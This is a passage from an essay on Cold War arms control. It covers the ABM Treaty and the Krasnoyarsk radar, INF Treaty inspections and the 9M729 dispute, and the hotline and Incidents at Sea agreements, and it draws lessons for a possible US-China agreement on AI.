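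The reasons for this change are less well documented than the change. ChinaTalk, drawing on the historian Hal Brands, points out that real negotiation began only when the Soviet Union was close to nuclear parity, which a treaty could help preserve. The Americans were also ahead in missile defense technology, so an unrestricted competition would have been expensive and Moscow would probably have lost it. Soviet leaders may also have come to accept McNamara's argument, but self-interest is enough to explain what they did.

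Hawks can find some support in the treaty's history. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase of Nixon's missile defense by a single vote, partly because his administration described it as a bargaining chip. Moscow then accepted limits while the Americans were building. If the program did work as a bargaining chip, the American lead helped produce the treaty.

### What the treaty limited and how each side watched

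The treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and soon shut it down, because it offered too little protection to justify the cost.

The full text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), also prohibited nationwide missile defenses, or a "base" for one. Neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. NTI says the treaty also banned launchers that reload rapidly and interceptors with several independently guided warheads. Either would have let 100 launchers stop many more incoming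 warheads.

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars because a missile defense needs them to track incoming warheads and they take years to build. A country that already had them could add interceptors and break out of the treaty fairly quickly. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's periphery, facing outward. According to a commentary that the Federation of American Scientists publishes with the treaty, radars in those positions would not contribute to an effective defense of the interior. The treaty did not restrict where countries could put radars for tracking objects in space.

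Each country monitored the other by national technical means. The treaty doesn't define the term, but in practice it covered photographic satellites, radars that tracked missile tests, and receivers that picked up radio signals from missiles in flight. The treaty gave neither country the right to send inspectors to the other, although Moscow invited Americans to look at some of its radars in 1987. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that under some treaties the two countries used only satellites, and presumably spies, to count each other's weapons.

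Article XII barred each country from interfering with the other's national technical means, so the Soviet Union could not, for example, blind an American satellite. It also barred both countries from deliberately concealing what the treaty limited, although a country that already assembled its missiles under a roof could continue to do so. Promising to leave American surveillance alone was a considerable change for Moscow. In 1960, a summit between Khrushchev and Eisenhower had collapsed over an American spy plane.

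Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the treaty created. The two delegations met in private at least twice a year to discuss suspected violations and to agree on procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher in view of the other side. The commission could not rule on who was right, but because it met in private, a government could explain or stop an activity without publicly admitting a violation. In one case the Americans saw what looked like new missile silos, which the accompanying agreement on offensive arms prohibited. Soviet delegates said they were command centers, and Soviet crews eventually laid out the parts for American satellites to photograph.

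Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, claimed in 1985 that the commission had failed to resolve any significant issue. Three years earlier, the US government had reported that in every case it had raised, Moscow had either stopped the activity or supplied information that eased American concerns.

### A radar in the wrong place

According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved a new series of early-warning radars in September 1979. It put one near Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk, to cover missiles arriving from the northeast. The site was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, and the antenna faced across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory. For an early-warning radar, the location and the orientation each violated Article VI.

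Podvig writes that Moscow hoped to avoid the problem by classifying the radar as space-tracking. It would certainly have tracked satellites, but it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala. A 1987 Los Angeles Times editorial, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, pointed out that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally. They would have had to be built in remote northeastern Siberia. In 1986 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had chosen the Krasnoyarsk site because it was near transportation and would save money (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

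American analysts identified the radar on satellite images in July 1983. Their report, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), compared it with similar radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. So for at least two years the Americans had overlooked a building that would eventually be 86 meters high. Clouds hid part of the site even in the first images that showed it.

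The analysts inferred the radar's purpose largely from its shape. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars. Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky, while those that managed the missile defenses around Moscow leaned at 25 degrees.

American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to the New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, said radars of this kind were the foundation of any nationwide defense, while CIA officials thought it could give early warning of an American attack but considered it vulnerable.

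The CIA's view has held up better. The radar's low frequency suited long-range warning, but it gave poor data for aiming interceptors, and nuclear explosions could easily disrupt it. American visitors in 1987 found ordinary windows and no protection against blast. Podvig doubts the gap in coverage was a serious problem, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not accurate enough for a disarming strike. If so, Moscow violated one of its most important treaties for a small benefit, apparently because complying would have cost more.

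### Six years of denials

The Americans raised the radar in the commission in the fall of 1983. Moscow replied that it was for tracking objects in space and maintained this for years, though Soviet officials knew this was false. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, wrote in an internal note of December 24, 1986, published by the National Security Archive, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward.

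In October 1985 Moscow offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if Washington gave up its own new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to take members of Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that he would suspend construction for a year, and Shultz answered that the radar had to be dismantled.

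That November, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, Yazov and Zaikov, set out further offers in a memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). As a last resort, they proposed removing the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

By August 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had conceded in private that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong location, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He offered to remove everything except its space-tracking functions. A formal review of the treaty then broke up in Geneva because Moscow still refused to dismantle the radar. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, Washington declared new nuclear agreements "impossible" while the radar stood. Washington also considered calling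 the radar a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

Shevardnadze gave way when he met Baker in Wyoming in September 1989. On October 23 he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had directly and openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls that claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years earlier. The Soviet Union then dismantled the radar.

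In the same speech, Shevardnadze said it was very important to admit mistakes and not hide them. Less than ten months later, he lied to Baker about germ weapons, using talking points from the office of Zaikov, who had also signed the radar memorandum. The same men were handling both violations, but the Americans had photographs of the radar, some taken from inside the fence, while for the germ program they relied heavily on a defector's account.

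### What made Moscow back down

American satellites found the radar late, but early enough for Washington to respond. The similar station at Pechora took about nine years to build and bring into operation. At that pace the Krasnoyarsk radar would not have begun operating until about 1990, and it would still have needed interceptors before it could defend anything.

But Moscow kept building the station for about four years after the United States first complained, and took two more years to agree to dismantle it.

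Ruhle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, credits the Soviet decision to dismantle the radar to consistent Western pressure, which continued despite Moscow's denials and counterclaims. Pressure was probably necessary, but it also required a Soviet leader who wanted something Washington could withhold. Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and he wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty as a barrier to American missile defenses. Shevardnadze gave both reasons when he defended the decision in parliament against complaints that seem to have come from the military.

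The United States had this leverage only because it had stayed in the treaty. If it had withdrawn when it found the radar, the Soviet Union would have had no obligation to dismantle the site and could legally have built more.

### American conduct

In March 1983, four months before the analysts identified the radar, Reagan called for a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty prohibited. The treaty allowed research toward one but banned developing and testing defenses in space. In 1985 his administration announced a "broad interpretation", under which that ban did not cover new technologies such as lasers.

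The argument depended on Article II of the treaty, which defines a missile defense system as one to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read this as a complete list, so a laser in space would fall outside the definition. On the traditional reading, "currently" shows that the list only gives the examples known in 1972.

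The negotiating record favors the traditional reading. Nixon instructed his negotiators to ban future systems in space as well as existing ones. Garthoff, the historian who later wrote about the FBI deception, was one of those negotiators, and he proposed the word "currently" after reminding his Soviet counterparts that future systems were possible. Karpov had already agreed that the ban would cover "any type of present or future components". Paul Nitze was the only American negotiator who later supported the broad interpretation. Congress blocked the tests that depended on it. American institutions therefore did restrain the government, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect, but they did so because a president was trying to reinterpret the treaty to permit what he wanted.

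The Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales also had some substance. Neither place is on the periphery of the United States, and Article VI makes no exception for new radars on an ally's territory. Washington answered that it was only modernizing stations that predated the treaty. This was a better defense than the Soviet space-tracking story because the older stations did exist, but the treaty does not clearly address replacing them with a more powerful type.

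In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in June 2002. Article XV let a country withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. American critics had long wanted to end the treaty's limits on missile defense. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* objected, for example, that the treaty blocked a radar planned for Shemya Island in Alaska and would arguably forbid one on a ship. Russia said that it did not feel threatened but called the withdrawal "a mistake", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

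The American withdrawal was legal and public, unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, and a hawk can reasonably treat that difference as important. Chinese officials could still ask how long the United States would stay in an AI agreement that had become inconvenient. The withdrawal also freed Russia to put radars wherever it liked. Russia began building a new early-warning radar at Yeniseysk in the 2010s, and in December 2016 its defense minister announced that the country's coverage had no gaps left.

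### What "the treaty held" means

Advocates of cooperation who say that the ABM Treaty held are right about its central bargain, since neither country built a nationwide missile defense in thirty years. The treaty was also supposed to slow the arms race, but it did less there because the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers while letting both countries put more warheads on each missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the treaty with making later reductions possible. That is plausible, because Moscow repeatedly tied cuts in its missiles to limits on American defenses, but nobody can know how many warheads the two countries would have built without the treaty.

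On the favorable reading, the ABM Treaty was a successful treaty with one serious violation. The radar never operated, it would have been a poor basis for a missile defense, and Moscow destroyed it while the treaty was still in force.

Hawks read the same events as proof that Moscow cheated even when the Americans were watching. Soviet officials approved an illegal site for the radar, apparently with a cover story in mind, and repeated that story for years after the Americans challenged it. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?* (Fisher, 1989), which the Heritage Foundation published days after Shevardnadze's speech, argued that Moscow had barely slowed its work on strategic defenses after 1972. But much of that work was legal, since the treaty permitted research and the defensive system around Moscow.

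The hawks are right that the Soviet government was dishonest. But Krasnoyarsk fits poorly with R Street's rule that governments cheat where compliance is hard to verify, because Moscow could not have expected to hide an 86-meter building from satellites indefinitely. It was relying on the possibility that the Americans would see the radar but might not be able to prove what it was for. The rule still holds if it covers violations that a government can explain away as well as those it can hide.

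The ABM Treaty is harder for Dodge and Hochberg to explain. Over thirty years, a government that cheated whenever it could would have built much more than one radar in a prohibited location. Moscow kept the limit that mattered most to the Americans, probably because a race in missile defenses would have hurt the Soviet Union too. Moscow broke a lesser rule when compliance was expensive.

How reassuring this is for AI depends partly on how quickly the technology develops. Washington had time to argue about the radar for six years because the radar was years from working. ChinaTalk observes that a new military capability generally took about a decade to reach the battlefield during the Cold War, while new AI capabilities arrive every few months. A forbidden AI project could easily be finished before a six-year dispute over it was settled.

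## The INF Treaty and on-site inspection

Verifying the ABM Treaty required Moscow only to tolerate foreign satellites. Letting in foreign inspectors was a much bigger step, and for decades Soviet governments refused to take it. Their refusal helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. Then in 1987 Gorbachev reversed the policy so thoroughly that he offered more inspection than the Americans wanted.

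### Three inspections a year or seven

Around 1960, seismic instruments could not always distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. They usually asked for 20 inspections a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that figure to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

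Khrushchev revived the offer of two or three on-site inspections in December 1962. Kennedy (1963) welcomed Soviet acceptance of the principle of inspection in a letter that the White House published the next month. By February the United States had come down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, records the Soviet diplomat Kuznetsov denying that the American number had any scientific basis. In July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on August 5, 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

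Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, opens his War on the Rocks article, *Proving the Negative*, with this dispute and draws warnings from it for AI. Daley (2026) argues that three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a seismologist. As another example from the same debate, he notes that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed it would be hard.

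Daley seems right about the numbers. Even the original 20 was only partly based on arithmetic, since seismology could not establish why a fifth of the tremors was the right sample.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he refused inspectors because they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." He had spent years boasting about Soviet missiles and was hiding how few there were. Burr and Montford report that American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers, so his complaint about spies also had some merit. A government can refuse inspectors without planning to cheat, so a Chinese refusal to open data centers would reveal little about Beijing's intentions.

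### The missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, told American interviewers that the defense minister and a few Party secretaries for military industry made the decision without consulting experts. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, reports that the missile designers and factories pushed hard for it.

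NATO responded in December 1979 by threatening to put 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles first. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if Moscow scrapped its existing intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and on November 23 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. The two sides held no negotiations on these missiles in 1984, as the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* recounts.

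The Pershing II worried Moscow more than any other American missile. It could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes, and Soviet leaders believed it could destroy their command posts before they could react. Gorbachev described the missiles as "a gun pressed to our temple", although American specialists said they lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the command posts.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with the missiles in Europe and half of the strategic weapons. The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan. According to Gorbachev's spokesman, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it, and they compared it to Reagan's zero option, whose drafters had similarly doubted that Moscow would accept. But Gorbachev was serious about the plan, and so was Reagan, who had to overrule officials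 who wanted to dismiss it as a publicity stunt.

Nothing came of abolition, but the zero option became a treaty, even though some of its drafters had probably intended it as propaganda. The motives behind a proposal are therefore a poor guide to what happens once the other side accepts it. Someone who suspects China's proposals on AI are propaganda could still gain from accepting one and seeing what Beijing does next.

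At Reykjavík in October 1986, Gorbachev tied a deal on the European missiles to limits on Reagan's missile defense program, and the Americans refused the package. On February 25, 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to negotiate on the missiles separately, and the Politburo agreed the next day. Yakovlev's main argument was that Reagan had less than two years left in office, a scandal had weakened him, and the American right would block any larger agreement unless Moscow made a dramatic first move.

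In April Gorbachev also agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet army had tested only to 400 kilometers, below the 500 at which the treaty's limits would begin. He made the concession at a meeting with Shultz, without inviting his chief military negotiator, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called it a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German landed a plane next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Yazov. Oddly, Gorbachev forced his generals to give up missiles they were proud of while Biopreparat continued its work on germ weapons.

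Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, while the United States destroyed 677 and 169, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The total was 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

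### How the inspections worked

The inspectors' first task was to check a list. When the treaty entered into force on June 1, 1988, the two governments exchanged updated inventories of every missile, launcher and related structure, with map coordinates, photographs and exact dimensions. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites and the United States 31, according to an official American history that the Federation of American Scientists publishes. Then the inspections began:

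1. In July and August 1988 each side visited every site on the other's list to confirm the numbers. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item.
2. They watched the destruction of the missiles, which crews mostly burned, crushed or blew up. Each country could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them.
3. When a base or factory stopped its work on these missiles, inspectors returned to confirm it.
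4. For 13 years each side could also make a fixed number of visits at short notice to places on the list, starting at 20 a year. The inspectors named the site only after they had landed in the country, and their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.
5. Up to 30 inspectors from each country lived beside one factory in the other and watched what came out of it.

American inspectors lived in Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived in Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the Pershing II. The Votkinsk plant had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had first stages that looked alike, and they left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars, so a factory manager could have passed off an SS-20 as an SS-25.

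Measurement largely solved the problem of telling banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters. American inspectors weighed and measured railcars big enough to hold an SS-20 and could scan the missile inside its canister. They could also have a canister opened for inspection eight times a year. They could patrol the perimeter at any hour but could never enter the plant. The Americans therefore learned whether banned missiles were leaving the factory, but very little about how the factory built the permitted ones.

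Washington kept the inspections from going further, so inspectors could visit only places on the lists. In March 1987 Moscow announced that it would accept inspections anytime and anywhere, which Savranskaya and Blanton say went well beyond what the Americans would accept. American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want Soviet officers in their own buildings, and later that year a Soviet spokesman publicly praised the softer American position. Moscow may have expected American resistance when it made the offer.

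The CIA's deputy director told senators in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the treaty's inspections could not guarantee that Moscow had no hidden missiles. Some American estimates of a possible hidden stock ran as high as 300 missiles. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that Moscow's lack of a motive to cheat was a better safeguard than any inspection. Moscow could aim its long-range missiles at the same European targets, and an army cannot safely rely on hidden missiles that it never test-fires.

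Missiles did turn up outside the inventories. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had 24 SS-23s, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria were found to have 24 each. The Soviet Union had handed over all 72 about two years before it signed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). Moscow argued that the missiles no longer belonged to it and that the treaty covered only American and Soviet weapons. That was a respectable legal argument, but during the negotiations Moscow had insisted that West Germany's Pershing missiles be eliminated without mentioning its own allies' SS-23s. American officials accused Moscow of bad faith. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), the Republican congressman Henry Hyde wrote that the belated discovery illustrated the verification problems of arms control in general.

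Baker concludes that INF-type inspection systems have had no known major failure and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. That conclusion is defensible if the SS-23s do not count as a violation. But 72 of these modern missiles sat in three European countries for years while inspectors checked the official lists a few hundred kilometers away.

### Why Gorbachev said yes

American hawks prefer to credit Western pressure. They argue that the SS-20 gave Moscow an advantage it would not trade away until NATO deployed its own missiles. The historian Stephan Kieninger describes NATO's 1979 decision as resting on the premise that arms control had to begin with an arms buildup. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. The Soviet government walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived, and it made its large concessions only after Gorbachev took over in 1985. Anatoly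 Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Reagan wanted. Still, the Pershing II helps explain why the Soviet military supported a treaty that required it to give up so many more missiles than the Americans did.

If pressure produced the INF Treaty, a Chinese leader would agree to limit AI when an American system frightened him and Washington offered to give it up. Hawks tend to adopt the pressure but not the offer. NATO made its threat and its offer on the same day, and it got the treaty by agreeing to scrap the missiles it had deployed. Staying ahead and refusing to sign anything, as Dodge and Hochberg recommend, would have left the Pershings and the SS-20s in place.

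Other scholars put more weight on the economy. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth argue that changes in global production put the Soviet Union under much heavier material pressure than earlier accounts had suggested, and that this pressure drove its foreign policy. In a separate essay, Wohlforth adds that standard realist theory, which explains states' behavior by their relative power, predicts that a declining state will appease a stronger one. Gorbachev believed the arms race was ruining the country, but the INF Treaty saved little money by itself, and destroying the SS-23s was expensive. The economy was also in trouble under his predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, who made no such offers.

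On this theory, China would concede very little while it was growing and catching up. American chip export controls might lead Beijing to negotiate if they did enough damage, but China would care less about any agreement it had signed if it recovered.

The remaining explanation is that Gorbachev and the people he promoted saw the world differently. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English criticizes Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting these "new thinkers". One of them, Anatoly Chernyaev, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the risk Gorbachev was taking was not a real one, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Reagan's conduct probably helped. In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), the historian Melvyn Leffler argues that Reagan's goodwill and evident wish to abolish nuclear weapons reassured Gorbachev, while many of Reagan's advisers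 distrusted Gorbachev.

I think the best explanation for the inspections is that Gorbachev did not expect an attack, so he had less to fear from letting the Americans see Soviet weaknesses. Khrushchev had kept inspectors out because he thought the Americans would exploit any weakness they found. By 1987 the Soviet Union had more weaknesses to hide, so economic decline alone could just as easily have made Moscow more secretive. Pressure and economic strain better explain why Moscow wanted a deal at all.

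A change of outlook is also the hardest of the three explanations to plan around. If it applies to China, the country's position depends heavily on what Xi or a successor comes to believe, and outsiders may not notice the change until it has happened. Few Americans in 1984 expected the Soviet Union to offer inspections that Washington would then turn down. No American policy could guarantee such a change, but Washington could make it easier by being willing to test a surprising Chinese offer and by not giving Beijing's hawks proof that they are right.

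### The 9M729

The last inspections took place in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ended. By then American inspectors had made 851 visits, and Soviet and successor-state inspectors had made 540, according to International Information Programs. The ban had no end date, but after that the two countries depended on their own intelligence to enforce it.

In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the INF Treaty banned. It did not name the missile, and Russia replied that the charge was vague and unproven. Late in 2017 American officials publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometers. In January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launch canister, from which they could not determine the missile's range.

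Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, had described the alleged method two months earlier. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile to long range from a fixed land launcher if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia first tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile. If Coats was right, the method resembled the cover story for the Krasnoyarsk radar. NATO's members endorsed the American finding in December 2018, though the public never saw most of the evidence.

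Russia made its own accusations, the most serious being that American missile defense sites in Romania and Poland used a launcher that could also fire cruise missiles. The United States answered that the land-based version lacked the equipment to do so, a claim outsiders had little means of checking. Russia had also been unhappy with the treaty for years. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that other countries were building the kinds of missiles the treaty banned, while only Russia and the United States were barred from having them. Some of those countries, including China, were Russia's neighbors.

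Trump announced on October 20, 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Both countries suspended the treaty the following February, and it lapsed on August 2, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The official reason was Russia's violation, but China was plainly a reason too. China had refused to join the treaty, and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate it if China were a member. In announcing the withdrawal, Trump said the United States would build the missiles the treaty banned unless both Russia and China agreed to stop. The day after the treaty ended, his defense secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to put them in Asia, preferably within months.

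China's missiles were probably not the only reason for the US withdrawal, since earlier presidents had stayed in the treaty despite them. But they help explain why Washington did not stay in and keep demanding that Moscow dismantle the weapon, as it had with the Krasnoyarsk radar. By 2018 many Americans thought the INF Treaty restrained the United States in its competition with China, which the treaty did not bind. A US-China agreement on AI could face the same problem if a third country caught up while the two members held back.

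### Whose evidence the treaty is

Hawks can say that Moscow broke this treaty too. It did so in secret, denied it for years, and deployed the missile even though the Americans knew about the violation. That fits Dodge and Hochberg's point about Versailles.

The INF record fits less well with their view that a state's type of government determines whether it cheats. The Soviet Union's Communist government destroyed its missiles while American inspectors watched, and Russia's post-Communist government later broke the treaty, though neither had the rule of law. Moscow's aims had changed. Gorbachev wanted the Pershings out of Germany and a less hostile West. Putin faced an enlarged NATO and neighbors with missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having, and he could hope for few concessions from Washington.

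The inspectors would quite possibly have missed the 9M729 even if inspections had continued. They had watched a ballistic missile plant and a list of old bases, while a different company developed the new cruise missile. American intelligence found it without them. Cooperation advocates may still blame the end of the inspections, since the known violation came only after the inspectors left, and R Street's rule that governments cheat where they can hide it would support that view. But the treaty failed because Russia no longer wanted it and the United States had its own reasons to let it end.

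On balance, the treaty supports the advocates' case. A hostile Communist government with a long record of secrecy accepted foreign inspectors and gave up far more than it got in return, and for about two decades Europe had none of the missiles it had feared most. But the treaty gives the advocates no reason to expect an agreement with Xi to hold under a later Chinese leader who saw less advantage in it.

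## The hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and their US-China counterparts

Enforcing the INF Treaty took more than a thousand inspections, which Moscow accepted only under Gorbachev. Other Soviet-American agreements required neither inspectors nor a change in Soviet outlook. Moscow agreed to a hotline with Washington in 1963, while Khrushchev was still refusing more than three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban. In 1972 it accepted rules for encounters between warships, soon after approving a large expansion of its secret germ-weapons program. The hotline and the naval rules were confidence-building measures, as is nearly everything the United States and China have agreed on about AI.

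### From telegrams to a teletype

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages that could decide whether the United States and the Soviet Union went to war traveled about as fast as business telegrams. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on Western Union, which sent a messenger to collect the text. Ambassador Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl, according to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. Khrushchev's long letter of October 26, which offered a way out, took roughly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. Before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with harsher terms. On October 28, partly to save time, Khrushchev also used the radio to announce that he would withdraw the missiles.

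The two governments signed a hotline agreement the following June and opened the link in August. The link was a teletype, which prints text typed at the other end, rather than the red telephone usually shown in films. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages lowered the risk of mistranslation and gave the recipient time to think before replying.

Kosygin first used the link in earnest on June 5, 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors. He and Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful may have been one Johnson sent on June 8, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. He told Kosygin that the carrier aircraft about to take off were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to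 threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

Both governments used the hotline again during the October 1973 war, but not for their most dangerous exchange. When Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops to Egypt unilaterally, Dobrynin read the message to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide and did not use the hotline to explain why. In December 1979, Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was false.

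Leaders used the hotline to explain, threaten and lie, and in the worst hours of 1973 they mostly bypassed it. Ruhl, who wants a similar line for AI, concedes that nobody can measure how much hotlines help, because most of the messages are secret and no crisis can be rerun without a hotline. The main arguments for having one are that it costs almost nothing and that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed what could happen without it.

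Later agreements widened the hotline's use. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, each country promised to tell the other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce missile launches in the other's direction. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 they extended the centers' role to cyber crises. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used this system on October 31, 2016, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

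### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, and their captains often risked collision to make the other ship turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flying near the carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Neither government wanted a captain's temper or a pilot's misjudged turn to start a war.

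Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty. It left each navy free to build and sail what it liked, and to go on spying on the other. It only regulated how they behaved when they met:

- Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and stay out of the way of the other side's formations.
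- A ship that is watching another must keep far enough away not to endanger it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and must not shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots must not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
- Each side must warn mariners several days ahead of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

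Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances. The Americans refused, and the agreement contains none, so captains had to judge how far away to stay. A 1973 protocol extended some of the protection to civilian ships.

The agreement also requires a yearly review. Delegations led by admirals met alternately in the two capitals, went through the year's complaints with photographs and logs, and mostly kept the results out of the press. The meetings were rather like those of the commission that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty, except that the delegates had commanded ships themselves. The delegations kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact between the two governments had stopped.

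Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents became rarer after the 1972 agreement. The usual American figures are more than a hundred incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year at some later point. These figures deserve some caution because the US Navy compiled them and had to decide which close passes were dangerous enough to include. Relations were also improving in the early 1970s for other reasons, which may explain some of the decline. The yearly reviews are perhaps better evidence than the totals, since both navies kept attending them when relations were bad, though neither had to.

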